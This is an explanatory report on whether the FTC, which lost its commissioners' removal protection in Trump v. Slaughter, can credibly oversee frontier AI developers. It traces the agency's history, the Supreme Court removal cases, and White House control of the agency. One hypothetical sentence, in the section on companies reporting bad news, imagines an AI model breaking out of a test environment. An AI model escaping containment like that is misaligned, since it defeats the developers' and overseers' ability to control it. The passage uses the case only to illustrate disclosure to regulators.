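# The FTC's independence after the 2025 commissioner removals and its fitness to oversee AI developers

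## The Federal Trade Commission and what makes an overseer credible

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is the main consumer protection agency of the United States. It also enforces antitrust law, a responsibility it shares with the Department of Justice. Congress created it in 1914 as what Americans now call an independent agency, meaning a federal agency whose leaders Congress meant to protect from being fired over policy disagreements with the president. The FTC no longer has that protection. President Trump fired its two Democratic commissioners in March 2025, and the Supreme Court upheld the firing in *Trump v. Slaughter* in June 2026. The agency is now investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies that build the most capable AI systems, which raises the question of whether an agency under the president's direction can credibly oversee such companies.

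### The commission that Congress designed

Congress drew on two older bodies when it designed the FTC. The Bureau of Corporations, created in 1903, investigated big companies but could not enforce anything against them. The FTC's structure came from the Interstate Commerce Commission, which Congress created in 1887 to police railroad rates. According to *The Original FTC* (Nachmany, 2025), the railroad commission had five members with fixed, staggered terms, no more than three of them from one party, and the president could remove a member for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". It began inside the Interior Department, whose secretary had to approve its staff and expenses, until Congress separated it from the department in 1889. By one account, the senator behind the railroad law wanted the commission out of the department because the incoming president, Benjamin Harrison,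 had been a railroad lawyer. By another, the interior secretary asked Congress to take it away. If the first account is right, people have worried about presidents being too friendly with a regulated industry for about as long as independent commissions have existed.

*An Act To create a Federal Trade Commission* (1914) followed the same pattern. The president appoints five commissioners with the Senate's consent, and no more than three may belong to the same party. Terms last seven years. Congress gave the first five commissioners terms of three, four, five, six and seven years so that their terms would expire one at a time. Anyone who fills a vacancy serves only the rest of the predecessor's term, which keeps the schedule intact. A president who serves four years therefore has between two and four expiring seats to fill, leaving aside resignations and deaths.

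The removal clause is now in 15 U.S.C. 41. It repeats the railroad commission's three grounds word for word but does not contain the word "only", which left it unclear whether a president could also remove commissioners for other reasons. In 1903 the Supreme Court had ruled that the same three grounds in a law on customs appraisers entitled an appraiser to notice and a hearing if the president invoked one of them, but that the president could still dismiss an appraiser without giving a reason. Nachmany points out that the appraisers, unlike the railroad commissioners, had no fixed terms, which may explain the result. In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), the Court treated the FTC's list as complete. From then until *Slaughter* overruled that decision, commissioners had for-cause protection, so a president could not lawfully fire one because of how they voted.

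The party limit did less on its own to keep the commission bipartisan. It caps one party at three seats without reserving the other two for anybody, and under the same section of the Code a vacancy does not impair the remaining commissioners' power to act. A president who nominates nobody from the other party can therefore end up with a one-party commission that still has all its legal powers. Once minority commissioners had their seats, the removal clause kept them in office.

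Presidents already had strong influence over the agency through its chair. In 1914 the commissioners chose their own chair, but a reorganization plan that President Truman sent to Congress in 1950 gave that choice to the president. It also put the chair in charge of hiring and supervising staff, distributing work and controlling spending. The full commission kept its say over general policy, the heads of major units and the division of money among major programs. A second plan, in 1961, let the commission delegate decisions to single commissioners or to staff, but allowed a majority less one (two members, on a full commission) to call any such decision back for review. President Kennedy said this rule was meant to preserve the commission's bipartisan character. Kovacic and Winerman (2015), in *The Federal Trade Commission as an Independent Agency*, judge that the 1950 change compromised the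 FTC's independence "in no small regard". Their view deserves some weight because Kovacic chaired the agency in 2008 and 2009 and Winerman worked there as a lawyer for more than thirty years.

They also warn against reading too much into the word "independent". The Congress of 1914 wanted the FTC to be distant from the White House in its daily business, but far less distant from Congress. Francis Newlands, the law's chief sponsor in the Senate, called for a body that would be "the servant of Congress". Separation from the White House was also incomplete, since the original law let the president, or either house of Congress, direct the commission to investigate a company for alleged antitrust violations, though that provision has fallen into disuse.

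### An enforcer, not a licensor

The FTC began as a competition agency. The FTC Act of 1914 banned "unfair methods of competition", and in 1938 Congress added a ban on "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" to Section 5 of the act. Most of the agency's consumer protection work rests on that second ban. The Senate committee that drafted the original ban considered listing the forbidden practices but decided against it because businesses could always invent new ones. That choice allows the law to cover chatbots, but it also leaves much to the judgment of whoever runs the agency.

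By its own count, the FTC has duties under more than 80 laws, on subjects as varied as textile labels, cigarette warnings, credit reports and ticket-buying software. A recent addition, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025, requires online platforms to remove certain nonconsensual sexual images within 48 hours of a victim's request. But the FTC lists banks, insurance companies, nonprofits, airlines and telephone-type carriers among the organizations that fall wholly or partly outside its authority.

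In almost all of this the FTC is an enforcement agency, which means that it acts on violations. Its leaders told the Senate in the *Testimony of the Federal Trade Commission* (2026) that Congress established it to be "a cop on the beat for our markets". A memo on its powers from the FTC (2025) sets out the steps:

1. Staff open an investigation, usually in private. In consumer protection matters they can send a civil investigative demand, a compulsory request for documents, written answers or testimony. If the company refuses, the FTC has to ask a federal court to enforce the demand.
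2. If the commission finds "reason to believe" that the company is breaking or has broken the law, it can sue in federal court or bring a case before an administrative law judge inside the agency.
3. In an inside case, either side can appeal the judge's decision to the commissioners, who thus rule on a complaint that the commission itself issued. A company that loses there can go to a federal appeals court.
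4. At any point the company may settle by accepting a consent order, which binds it to specified conduct and exposes it to penalties if it breaks the terms.

Unlike the FTC, a licensing regulator must give approval before a company can act. For example, a drug maker must show the Food and Drug Administration that a new medicine is safe and effective, and cannot sell it until the agency approves. The FTC's nearest equivalent is merger review. Companies that plan a large merger must notify the government and wait, and a request for more information lengthens the wait. But they do not need a license from the FTC, which has to start a case if it objects.

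The difference matters for political control. Every company that wants a license has to apply, so a licensing regulator builds a record of how it treated each applicant. An enforcement agency picks its targets from a very large population, and most of its power lies in choosing whom to investigate, sue, settle with or leave alone. Kovacic and Winerman note that no court reviews an FTC decision to drop a matter, or to accept a settlement in one of its administrative cases. A favor to a friendly company may therefore leave no trace except the absence of a lawsuit. Licensing has political risks too, because an official who can withhold approval can hold up an entire business.

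### What overseeing a frontier developer would involve

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. An overseer would need to find out what a new model can do and whether its safeguards work, check the company's public statements against its internal records, learn promptly when something goes wrong, and have the authority to require a repair or a halt. This oversight would cover customers, who may buy a product because of a false promise, as well as people who never bought anything and events during testing, before a product is on sale.

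The FTC does not approve AI models before release. It acts afterwards, or when it has reason to think that a violation is happening or about to happen, and the company holds nearly all the information the agency would need. The FTC therefore depends heavily on what developers are willing to disclose, and on their belief that it will use the information for its stated purpose.

### Five tests

Most published work on what makes a regulator trustworthy comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body whose members are mainly rich democracies. *Being an Independent Regulator* (OECD, 2016) draws on a survey of 48 regulators in 26 countries. Nearly all of them oversee utilities such as energy, water and telecommunications, so their experience applies to AI only by analogy, although the OECD holds that every regulator faces the question of what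 counts as appropriate influence. The OECD also notes that a regulator inside a ministry can be more independent than a legally separate one. The tests below therefore concern how an overseer behaves, and treat its legal structure as evidence of how it is likely to behave.

A credible regulator does not have to ignore elected officials. Kovacic and Winerman consider the protections that would isolate an agency completely, including secure tenure and a budget that no politician controls, but reject the full set because the public could not hold such an agency to account. They argue that an agency's independence from politicians should depend on the task. It needs the most independence when it judges a case, nearly as much when it decides whether to bring one, a good deal when it investigates a named company, and less when it studies a whole industry. On their view, politicians may properly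 argue that merger review is too strict or too lax, but should not be able to stop the agency from blocking a particular merger. So when the FTC told the Senate in April 2026 that it was often "the tip of the spear" for the administration's priorities, that alone did not show a fault. It would be a problem if those priorities included action against a particular company.

**It treats like cases alike.** Since 2012, the OECD has recommended that governments organize their regulators so that people can be confident decisions are made "on an objective, impartial and consistent basis". The Regulatory Review's *Searching for Real Regulatory Independence* (2016) compares regulators in this respect to judges and sports referees. For example, two developers that make the same false promise about deleting users' conversations should face the same demands, whatever their political connections. An agency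 with limited staff cannot pursue every violation, and the FTC's stated policy is to go after the practices that do the most harm, so unequal treatment is not proof of bias. But the agency should be able to give a nonpolitical reason for the difference.

A credible overseer can act against the president's allies. If a developer hides a serious data leak, and its owner paid for much of the president's campaign, the agency still investigates and, if the evidence holds up, sues. Kovacic and Winerman write that a system of competition law quickly loses its legitimacy through abuses such as rewarding campaign contributors and protecting established firms from new competitors. A failure to act against allies is the hardest failure for an outsider to detect, because it consists of cases the agency didn't bring.

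**It can leave the president's opponents alone when they have done nothing wrong.** A developer that publicly attacks the White House's AI policy, and has broken no law, should not receive a demand for its internal emails the following month. Winning in court later would not undo the harm. Kovacic and Winerman stress that an investigation can be expensive for its target before the agency issues any complaint, and can damage the target's reputation as soon as it becomes public. But a company that has broken the law should not gain immunity by opposing the president.

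**Companies can safely tell it bad news.** A developer that discovers its model broke out of a test environment can report this the next morning without the report being used against it in an unrelated political dispute. The OECD's principles contain no exact counterpart to this test, but it follows from a problem the OECD does discuss, which is that companies know far more about their business than regulators do. The FTC has some of the protections this test requires. Its investigations are ordinarily non-public, and the FTC Act sets conditions for keeping a company's material confidential, though the agency may share it with other enforcement agencies under assurances of confidentiality. Protection for companies that volunteer information is much narrower. The law shields certain businesses, such as internet service providers and credit bureaus, from liability when they pass on suspicions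 of fraud or complaints from consumers. It does not promise lenient treatment to an AI developer that reports a fault in its own model.

**It has the legal powers and skills the job needs.** When a developer advertises that its model will refuse to help build a weapon, the agency's staff can examine the tests behind the claim, and the law lets the agency require a correction if the claim is false. The OECD treats the ability to attract and keep expert staff as a condition of both independence and competence, and warns that politicians can steer a regulator by restricting its budget, most easily when they vote on it every year. This test depends least on who can fire the commissioners, since an FTC with all the removal protections of 1935 could still fail it for lack of engineers. In its April 2026 testimony, the agency was still looking for people with the right background to enforce the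 TAKE IT DOWN Act, about a month before its powers under that law took effect. Checking whether a platform removed an image within 48 hours is far simpler than judging the safeguards on a frontier model.

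## How commissioners lost their protection from removal

The Constitution provides for the appointment and impeachment of senior officials but doesn't say whether a president may fire them. Congress began debating that question in 1789. The Supreme Court answered it in 1926 and again in 1935, but the two rulings were hard to reconcile. The 1935 case concerned an FTC commissioner, as did the later case in which the Court abandoned that ruling.

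### The postmaster and the commissioner

President Wilson fired Frank Myers, the postmaster in Portland, Oregon, without the Senate consent that an 1876 law required. Myers sued for his back pay, and the Supreme Court ruled against him in *Myers v. United States* (1926). Chief Justice William Howard Taft, a former president, reasoned that no president can carry out the laws alone, so he must be free to choose his helpers and to dismiss those he can no longer answer for. Chief Justice John Roberts relied heavily on this reasoning in the Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026). Taft's language was broad enough to cover nearly every official a president appoints, but the 1876 law was narrow. It required the Senate's consent for a removal and, unlike the FTC Act, did not limit the reasons for which a president could fire someone.

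William Humphrey's case, nine years later, was about that kind of limit. Humphrey was a Republican former congressman with close ties to the Northwest lumber business. He had once called the FTC "an instrument of oppression and disturbance and injury", and he stayed on as a commissioner after the Democrats won the 1932 election. President Franklin Roosevelt wanted someone friendlier to the New Deal and asked him to resign. When Humphrey refused, Roosevelt fired him in a one-line letter that gave no cause. Humphrey died soon afterwards, and the executor of his estate sued for the unpaid salary, which is why the case is called *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*.

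The Court ruled unanimously for the estate. Justice George Sutherland accepted that presidents could fire "purely executive officers" at will, but held that FTC commissioners were not among them because their work was "quasi-legislative" and "quasi-judicial". Congress had banned "unfair methods of competition" without defining them, so the commissioners filled in the details, which resembled lawmaking. They also investigated industries and reported to Congress. Their judicial work was to rule on charges against companies, and they could advise courts on remedies in antitrust cases. Sutherland reasoned that none of this used the president's own power, so the commissioners answered to Congress and the courts. He also argued that nobody can count on an official to resist the wishes of a person who may dismiss him at any moment.

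The practical reason is more convincing today than the categories. The commissioners of 1935 also decided which companies to charge, which is a prosecutor's job. Sutherland could fit that job into his categories only by using the word "quasi", which Justice Robert Jackson described in 1952 as "a smooth cover which we draw over our confusion".

The House nevertheless relied on the decision within weeks, adding removal protections to the bill creating the National Labor Relations Board, which handles disputes between employers and unions. A House report cited the Humphrey ruling as the reason. The same year, Congress reaffirmed similar protections for the governors of the Federal Reserve, the central bank. In 1958 the Court, again unanimously, applied the precedent to a commission that compensated Americans held prisoner or interned during the Second World War.

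### A precedent loses its reasoning

*Morrison v. Olson* (1988) concerned the independent counsel, a prosecutor who investigated suspected crimes by high officials and could be removed only for cause. Prosecuting is executive work, so Sutherland's categories could not justify the protection. Chief Justice William Rehnquist upheld it anyway, with one justice dissenting, because it did not keep the president from doing his constitutional job. In a footnote he conceded that even the powers the FTC held in 1935 would now count as executive "at least to some degree". The Court had thus extended the result of *Humphrey's Executor* but discarded its reasoning, so both sides had grounds for claiming in 2026 that *Morrison* supported them.

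The next two cases went against Congress. *Free Enterprise Fund* (2010) concerned a board that oversees company auditors under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The president could not fire the board's members himself. The SEC's commissioners could, but only for cause, and the Court assumed that the commissioners were also protected from removal. It struck down this double layer of protection. In *Seila Law* (2020) it struck down the protection of the single director who ran the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. Roberts, who wrote the main opinion, left *Humphrey's Executor* in place as an exception for multimember expert agencies without substantial executive power, but said the 1935 account of the FTC had not withstood the test of time. He also suggested, in a passage that two other justices joined, that Congress could repair the bureau by making it a multimember commission,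 and Justice Sonia Sotomayor reminded him of that passage six years later.

After 2020, a binding precedent still supported FTC commissioners' protection from removal, but the Supreme Court no longer accepted the facts on which that precedent was based.

### From the firing letters to the Supreme Court

When President Trump returned to office in January 2025, the FTC had three Democratic commissioners and two Republicans. He made one of the Republicans, Andrew Ferguson, chair. The previous chair, Lina Khan, resigned a few weeks later, as former chairs usually do, which left two members from each party. Trump could have gained a Republican majority by waiting for the Senate to confirm his choice for Khan's seat.

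In March 2025, President Trump fired both remaining Democrats, Alvaro Bedoya and Rebecca Slaughter. He had nominated Slaughter in 2018, and the Senate had confirmed her unanimously. In his letters, he accused neither of them of inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, the grounds for removal listed in the FTC Act. He wrote that their "continued service on the FTC" was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, and relied on his authority under Article II, the part of the Constitution that deals with the presidency. Because he had cited none of the Act's grounds, the government had to challenge the Act itself or the power of judges to undo a firing.

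The two commissioners sued together. Bedoya then formally resigned, and the district court in Washington dismissed his claims as moot because they no longer involved a live dispute. Slaughter continued alone, and in July 2025 the court ruled in her favor. The judge considered herself bound by *Humphrey's Executor*, which dealt with the same agency and the same clause. She declared that Trump had exceeded his legal powers and ordered officials not to interfere with Slaughter's work. On September 2 a divided appeals court refused to suspend that order. The two judges in the majority thought the government had no prospect of winning while the 1935 precedent stood. Judge Neomi Rao dissented, arguing that the precedent did not allow agencies outside the president's control to exercise considerable executive power.

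The Supreme Court had already hinted that it agreed with Rao. Trump had dismissed dozens of officials from agencies with similar protections, and members of at least eight agencies had sued, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). In May 2025 the justices let the president keep one of them, Gwynne Wilcox of the National Labor Relations Board, out of office while her case continued, because the government was likely to show that her board exercised considerable executive power. Later in September they let him keep Slaughter out too, without a written explanation, and took over her case before the appeals court had decided it. They heard argument on December 8, 2025 and ruled for the president, six to three, on June 29, 2026.

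### The majority's argument

Roberts begins with the opening words of Article II, which give "the executive Power" to "a President". He stresses that the drafters knew the alternatives, since most states in 1787 had governors who could act only with a council's consent. Alexander Hamilton argued that council members could hide their faults behind one another, and the drafters chose one person so that the public would know whom to blame. One person cannot do all the work, so Congress creates departments and the president fills them with officers. Roberts treats these officers as assistants who use only the president's power. If they could use it against his wishes and keep their jobs, he would no longer hold all of it. No clause grants the president a power to remove them at will, so Roberts infers one from the structure of the office.

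Roberts cites the first Congress as confirmation. In 1789 the House debated who could dismiss the new secretary of foreign affairs. Some members thought the Senate had to agree, and others believed Congress could settle the matter however it liked. James Madison's group held that the Constitution had already given the power to the president. The bill originally described the secretary as "removable by the President", but the House deleted those words because they made it look as if Congress were granting the power. The replacement clause provided for custody of the department's papers whenever the president removed the secretary, which presupposed that he already had the power to do so. Lawyers call this episode the Decision of 1789. Roberts concludes from it that Congress cannot restrict a power the president holds directly under the Constitution, such as the power to pardon.

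Roberts's reliance on the Decision of 1789 is the most doubtful step in his argument. The House was deciding whether a president could dismiss an officer without the Senate's consent. As Sotomayor points out, no version of the bill dealt with limits on the president's reasons for dismissal. She also cites a 2006 article by the legal scholar Saikrishna Prakash, who concluded that the Decision of 1789 did not deny Congress the authority to modify the removal power. The citation is awkward for Roberts because he relies on Prakash's later work elsewhere in the opinion. His best evidence is a speech in which Madison told the House that the legislature had no right to diminish or modify the executive power, but the speech is much weaker evidence of what the House decided than of what Madison thought.

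Roberts's argument is stronger when he relies on the Court's own decisions. The justices had treated suing lawbreakers as executive work in 1976, and writing rules under authority from Congress as executive work in 1983. He then describes what the Court found the FTC doing in 2026. The agency issues binding rules, decides cases against companies in-house and sues in federal court, where it obtained a $2.5 billion judgment against Amazon in September 2025. *Humphrey's Executor* protected only officials who exercised no part of the executive power, and Slaughter did not claim that this described the modern FTC. Her lawyer also accepted that *Seila Law* was right and that presidents have a removal power unless Congress limits it.

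Sotomayor was left arguing that Congress may set reasonable limits on removal. Roberts questioned how far those limits could extend, writing that her theory would let Congress shield the heads of the Environmental Protection Agency, the Department of Commerce and most of the Department of Justice. Sotomayor replied that Congress had not done so in the ninety years when the precedent was law, and that courts could still strike down a statute that kept a president from doing his own job. Her answer is reassuring about what Congress would be likely to do, but it doesn't give judges a clear rule for deciding which limits are allowed.

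The majority then overruled whatever was left of *Humphrey's Executor*. The Court usually considers who has relied on a precedent before overruling it, and Slaughter argued that Congress had designed agency after agency on the assumption that it could protect their leaders. Roberts replied that Congress cannot gain the president's power by occupying it for a long time, as a squatter may gain title to land. He also denied that independence produces neutral government by experts. He argued that agencies that escape the president's control tend to fall under the influence of Congress, quoting in support a 2001 article by Elena Kagan, now one of the three dissenters. The FTC's history partly supports him, since the chief Senate sponsor of the 1914 law wanted the commission to serve Congress.

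Roberts ends his discussion of reliance by arguing that presidential control of an agency makes it accountable, because voters know whom to thank or blame. This argument works well for lawsuits and new rules, which are public, but badly for cases the agency quietly drops, because voters cannot blame anyone for a decision they never hear about. Yet Roberts places the choice of whom to sue at the center of executive power, so the ruling gives presidents the firmest control over the decisions that are hardest for the public to judge.

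The majority removed the commissioners' protection against firing but left the FTC with all its powers. Roberts reserved for a later case the question of whether Congress would have wanted an agency to have those powers without that protection.

### Gorsuch's warning

Justice Neil Gorsuch joined the majority in full and wrote sixteen pages about that omission. In his account, early twentieth-century reformers such as Woodrow Wilson wanted agencies run by neutral experts who would be insulated from politics and hold legislative and judicial power as well as executive power. He says the agencies never quite got such experts, and notes that Humphrey himself seems to have owed his job more to party loyalty than to expertise. The protection from removal did last, and Gorsuch thinks it may have encouraged Congress to give the agencies far more power than it would have given a president. He writes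 that with the protection gone, the agencies still have that power, including the power to try cases internally, but the president now controls it.

Gorsuch is especially worried about several agencies acting against the same company. A company out of favor with the White House might survive an investigation by the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting, but not if another agency then outlawed one of its long-standing practices, a third opened an in-house case against it and a fourth announced a new crime. When each agency's leaders had some protection from removal, a president would have struggled to arrange this. Gorsuch doesn't allege that any president has done so, but he mentions that in 2025 the FCC's chairman threatened broadcasters with "additional work" for his agency over a late-night host's remarks. He also cites the FTC's power to define and prosecute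 "unfair or deceptive" practices, which the agency uses against AI companies, as an example of excessively broad authority.

Gorsuch's remedy is less convincing than his diagnosis. Congress gave powers away by simple majority, but a president would probably veto an attempt to take them back, and overriding the veto would require a two-thirds majority. Gorsuch therefore looks to the courts. He wants judges to enforce the rule that Congress may not delegate its lawmaking power, to require clear authorization from Congress when an agency claims extraordinary powers, and to send more disputes to independent judges and juries. No other justice joined his opinion, and he admits that the Court has sometimes avoided applying the rule against delegation. His remedy depends on what the Court might do in future cases, while the transfer of power to the president has already happened.

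### The dissent

Sotomayor, joined by Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson, took the unusual step of summarizing her dissent aloud. WTTW's *Supreme Court Says Fed's Cook Can Keep Her Job for Now* (2026) reported that she told the courtroom the ruling could lead to "submission, instability, and even oppression". Her written opinion is more guarded and concedes that nobody on either side knows whether stronger presidential control will make government more responsive or more oppressive. This uncertainty is central to her case, because she thinks elected politicians, not judges, should make such a choice and answer for it.

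A good deal of history supports Sotomayor. After creating the railroad commission in 1887, Congress protected the leaders of dozens of agencies from removal. More than a dozen presidents worked with these laws, and none vetoed one. Roberts answered that long practice cannot make an unconstitutional device lawful. He gave the example of the legislative veto, which let a single chamber of Congress cancel an executive decision. The Court struck it down in 1983, after Congress had used it in nearly 300 provisions over fifty years. Sotomayor has the stronger argument on this point, because the legislative veto broke explicit rules about how a bill becomes law, while removal protections break no explicit rule.

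The text's silence helps her in other ways. The president needs the Senate's consent to appoint senior officers, so the old maxim that whoever appoints may also remove does not obviously give the president alone the power to remove them. Hamilton wrote in *The Federalist* No. 77 that the Senate's consent would be necessary "to displace as well as to appoint". Roberts replied that "displace" may have meant "replace", and that by 1793 Hamilton described removal as part of the president's power. The English Parliament also often restricted the Crown's power to dismiss officials, which makes it harder to argue that everyone in 1787 understood executive power to include firing at will.

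Her examples of independent agencies from the founding period are weaker. One is the Sinking Fund Commission of 1790, which managed the national debt. The president could not dismiss the vice president or the chief justice, who held two of its five seats. But the other three members were cabinet secretaries he could dismiss at will, so he could control a majority.

Her treatment of *Humphrey's Executor* also has a weakness. She argues that the FTC could already investigate, make rules and bring cases in 1935, so nothing fundamental has changed since the Court approved its structure. If so, Sutherland was wrong to say that the commissioners exercised no executive power. She answers this with *Morrison*, in which the Court upheld a prosecutor's protection from removal even though it admitted that his work was executive. Roberts accuses her of keeping the parts of the 1935 decision that she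 likes. She offers a less drastic solution that he never really addresses. If Congress gave the FTC too much power over the years, the Court could have struck down the excess powers and kept the commissioners' protection from removal.

Sotomayor is most persuasive on how the ruling affects the rest of the FTC's design. She observes that a president can evade the limit on each party's seats by firing everyone from the other party, and cites the FTC, which had two members and no Democrats by the day of the decision. A president can also cut short the seven-year terms whenever he likes. He could fire enough members to reduce a commission to its chair, or empty all five seats on his first day, although he would still need the Senate to confirm replacements. Roberts doesn't directly answer the point about party balance, but he implies that Congress was never entitled to strike that kind of balance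 at the president's expense.

She also argues that the old system gave voters plenty of influence. Presidents chose the chair, shaped the budget and could still dismiss a commissioner who neglected the job, and the FTC's priorities shifted noticeably from one administration to the next. These facts undercut the claim that protected commissioners answered to nobody, and imply that the protection gave them less independence than its admirers sometimes suppose.

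### The Federal Reserve exception

On the same day, Roberts wrote for a different majority in the Supreme Court's *Trump v. Cook* (2026). In August 2025 the head of the federal housing finance agency publicly accused Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, of mortgage fraud. He alleged that in 2021, before she joined the Fed, she had claimed two homes as her principal residence to get better loans. Within half an hour Trump demanded her resignation, and five days later he sent her a letter firing her "for cause". No president had tried to fire a governor in the Fed's 111 years. Cook sued, and a district court ordered that she stay in office during the case.

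The government asked the Supreme Court to suspend that order and lost five to four. Roberts, Kavanaugh and the three *Slaughter* dissenters held that courts may review a president's claim to have cause, and that the cause must be substantial, given the seriousness of the alleged misconduct and how closely it relates to the governor's duties. They also held that Cook was entitled to see the evidence and respond before losing her job. Without such limits, Roberts wrote, any past misstep could become a pretext for removal, and a governor would weigh that risk when deciding "what to say and how to vote".

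Sutherland had made much the same point about FTC commissioners in 1935. The *Slaughter* majority did not deny that fear of dismissal affects how officials behave, but held that the Constitution makes this effect irrelevant for the FTC. The *Cook* majority held that the effect is relevant for the Federal Reserve.

Roberts explains the difference historically. Congress chartered national banks in 1791 and 1816 and left them largely in private hands. At the second, the president could appoint and remove only 5 of the 25 directors. The FTC has no such predecessor, but Roberts sees the Federal Reserve as the successor to these banks and reads their charters as proof that the founding generation wanted to keep politics out of monetary policy.

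The exception for the Federal Reserve is the weakest part of the two rulings. Besides managing money, the modern Federal Reserve can seek penalties of up to $1 million a day, which looks a lot like the law enforcement that led the Court to end the FTC's protection. Axios' *What the Supreme Court has said about Trump's ability to fire Fed* (2025) quotes Kagan calling the exception a "puzzle" when the justices first outlined it in the *Wilcox* order of May 2025. She wrote that the bank's independence rested on the same foundations as that of the other agencies. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who had joined Roberts in *Slaughter*, also wrote in her *Cook* dissent of a "serious tension" between the rulings, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026). Justice Clarence Thomas declined to join the part of *Slaughter* that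 set the Federal Reserve aside, and in *Cook* he said he would strike down the governors' protection as well if the Court had to reach the question.

Cook's future remained unsettled because the justices did not decide whether the allegations against her were true or would amount to cause. They also left the full meaning of "cause" for later. Graham Steele, a former Treasury official quoted in Semafor's *Supreme Court punts on future Fed firings*, said it was unclear how a second attempt by Trump to remove a governor would turn out.

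### Specialized courts, junior officials and reinstatement

The majority in *Slaughter* also declined to rule on specialized courts such as the Tax Court and the Court of Federal Claims. These courts sit outside Article III, the part of the Constitution that protects ordinary federal judges, so any job security their members have comes from Congress. Roberts noted that nobody had briefed the question. Sotomayor doubted that he could draw a principled line, because the Court regards rulings made inside the executive branch as executive acts, and its 1958 decision protecting the war claims commissioners relied directly on the precedent that *Slaughter* overruled.

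Officials below the top rank may also lose their protection from removal. The Court has twice let Congress restrict the firing of "inferior officers", who work under a superior whom the president appoints, and it did not overrule those decisions in *Slaughter*. But the Congressional Research Service warns that the reasoning in *Slaughter* may apply to these officers too, and perhaps also to administrative law judges and civil servants. At argument, the government's lawyer did not deny that the reasoning extends at least to inferior officers. This matters to the FTC because an administrative law judge first hears its in-house cases. An accused company would have less reason to trust that hearing if the judge could lose the job for ruling against the agency.

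Whether courts can reinstate a fired official is now partly settled. The government argued in *Slaughter* that they cannot, even when the firing was illegal. The majority found the firing lawful, so it did not need to decide. Sotomayor would have rejected the argument, and pointed out that in 1959 the Court had upheld an order reinstating a government employee.

In *Cook* the majority partly accepted her view, holding that a judge may keep a governor in office during a lawsuit if the governor has shown that she will probably win and meets the other conditions for a temporary order. Roberts drew on an old practice in which one set of courts protected the person already holding an office while another decided who was entitled to it. The Congressional Research Service reads this as guidance for removal cases in general. It may help less when the official has already been forced out, since the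 practice Roberts described protected people who still held their posts. In *Wilcox*, the Court had also judged it more harmful to let a removed official keep using executive power than to keep a wrongly removed one from working. None of this would help an FTC commissioner much, because judges can reinstate only someone whose removal was unlawful, and the president no longer needs a statutory reason to fire a commissioner.

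## How a president directs the agency day to day

A president who can fire commissioners at will rarely needs to. The White House steers the FTC mostly by choosing its chair, filling seats or leaving them empty, and issuing written orders about rules, spending and legal questions. President Trump has also put the agency's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, on a White House task force for AI.

### The threat of removal

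Since *Slaughter*, a president can dismiss a commissioner with a short letter. This power creates no formal duty for the agency, but it can influence decisions without any threat to use it. A commissioner who knows what the president wants and would like to stay in office can infer that acting against those wishes risks dismissal.

This makes pressure from the White House hard to prove or disprove. At a Senate hearing in April 2026, a senator pressed Ferguson on whether anyone in the White House had asked him to bring or drop a case, or to decide one in a certain way (Lima-Strong, 2026, *Transcript*). Ferguson said no. He later told another senator that he had discussed policy questions before the FTC with White House advisers, but he would not comment on any conversations with Trump. Kovacic and Winerman would see nothing improper in talks about policy. But very few companies build frontier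 models, so a discussion of policy toward them can easily become a discussion of a particular company.

The threat of removal has practical limits. The White House has to know about a decision before it can punish anyone for it, and much of the FTC's work is obscure. In one week of October 2026, its work included a $1.85 million settlement over misleading claims about martial arts franchises, according to Crowell & Moring's *FTC Updates* (2026). The president also cannot fill a fired commissioner's seat without the Senate, and the threat means little to a commissioner who is ready to leave. Ferguson and his one remaining colleague, Mark Meador, told the senators that they would accept dismissal by a future Democratic president.

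### The choice of chair

The chair matters more in an ordinary week, because the chair hires and supervises the staff and controls spending. In February 2025 Ferguson, whom Trump had picked as chair, put Christopher Mufarrige in charge of the Bureau of Consumer Protection, which investigates unfair or deceptive practices. On November 9, 2026 Trump nominated Mufarrige to the commission (Greenberg Traurig, *FTC Leadership Changes Continue*, 2026), where he would vote on the bureau's cases. A president unhappy with a chair can give the title to another commissioner without firing anyone.

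In September 2026, Ferguson said that Trump would set AI policy for the federal government, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. That April, the FTC had described its accomplishments as work "in support of" the administration's agenda. Attorneys at the law firm Wiley, writing in Law360's *FTC's Changing Model Raises Questions About Its Mission*, expect that greater presidential control will make enforcement shift more when administrations change. An understanding that a company reaches with one chair may therefore not last beyond the next election.

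The chair still has only one vote, however, and in the summer of 2026 Ferguson needed a second one and did not get it.

### Two commissioners and three empty seats

As of early December 2026, the only commissioners are Ferguson and Meador, both Republicans. The Senate confirmed Meador in 2025 without any Democratic votes, giving Republicans a 3-0 majority, according to Engadget's *Trump now has full control of the FTC*. The third Republican, Melissa Holyoak, later left for a federal law enforcement job. Trump nominated David MacNeil, chief executive of the car accessories company WeatherTech, but withdrew the nomination on the day he nominated Mufarrige. Mufarrige had his hearing on December 1, according to National Law Review's *Senate Commerce Committee Questions Federal Trade Commission Nominee*.

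If the Senate confirms the nominee, the commission will have as many Republicans as the law allows, and the last two seats could go only to non-Republicans. Trump would have little reason to fill them, since new members might disagree with the chair.

Two people can run the FTC because of a rule that the agency wrote for itself. The FTC Act does not set a quorum, the number of members who must take part for a decision to count, as Justia notes in its summary of a 1967 Supreme Court case. For many years the agency followed the common-law rule and required a majority of the whole commission. The FTC (2005) lowered the requirement to a majority of the members in office who have not stepped aside from the matter. The law firm Kelley Drye, in *Can Two FTC Commissioners of the Same Party Constitute a Quorum?*, stresses that the agency made this change on its own. A decision also needs votes from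 a majority of the commissioners taking part, according to the text in LegalFix's *Conduct of business*. On a two-member commission, both members must therefore take part and agree.

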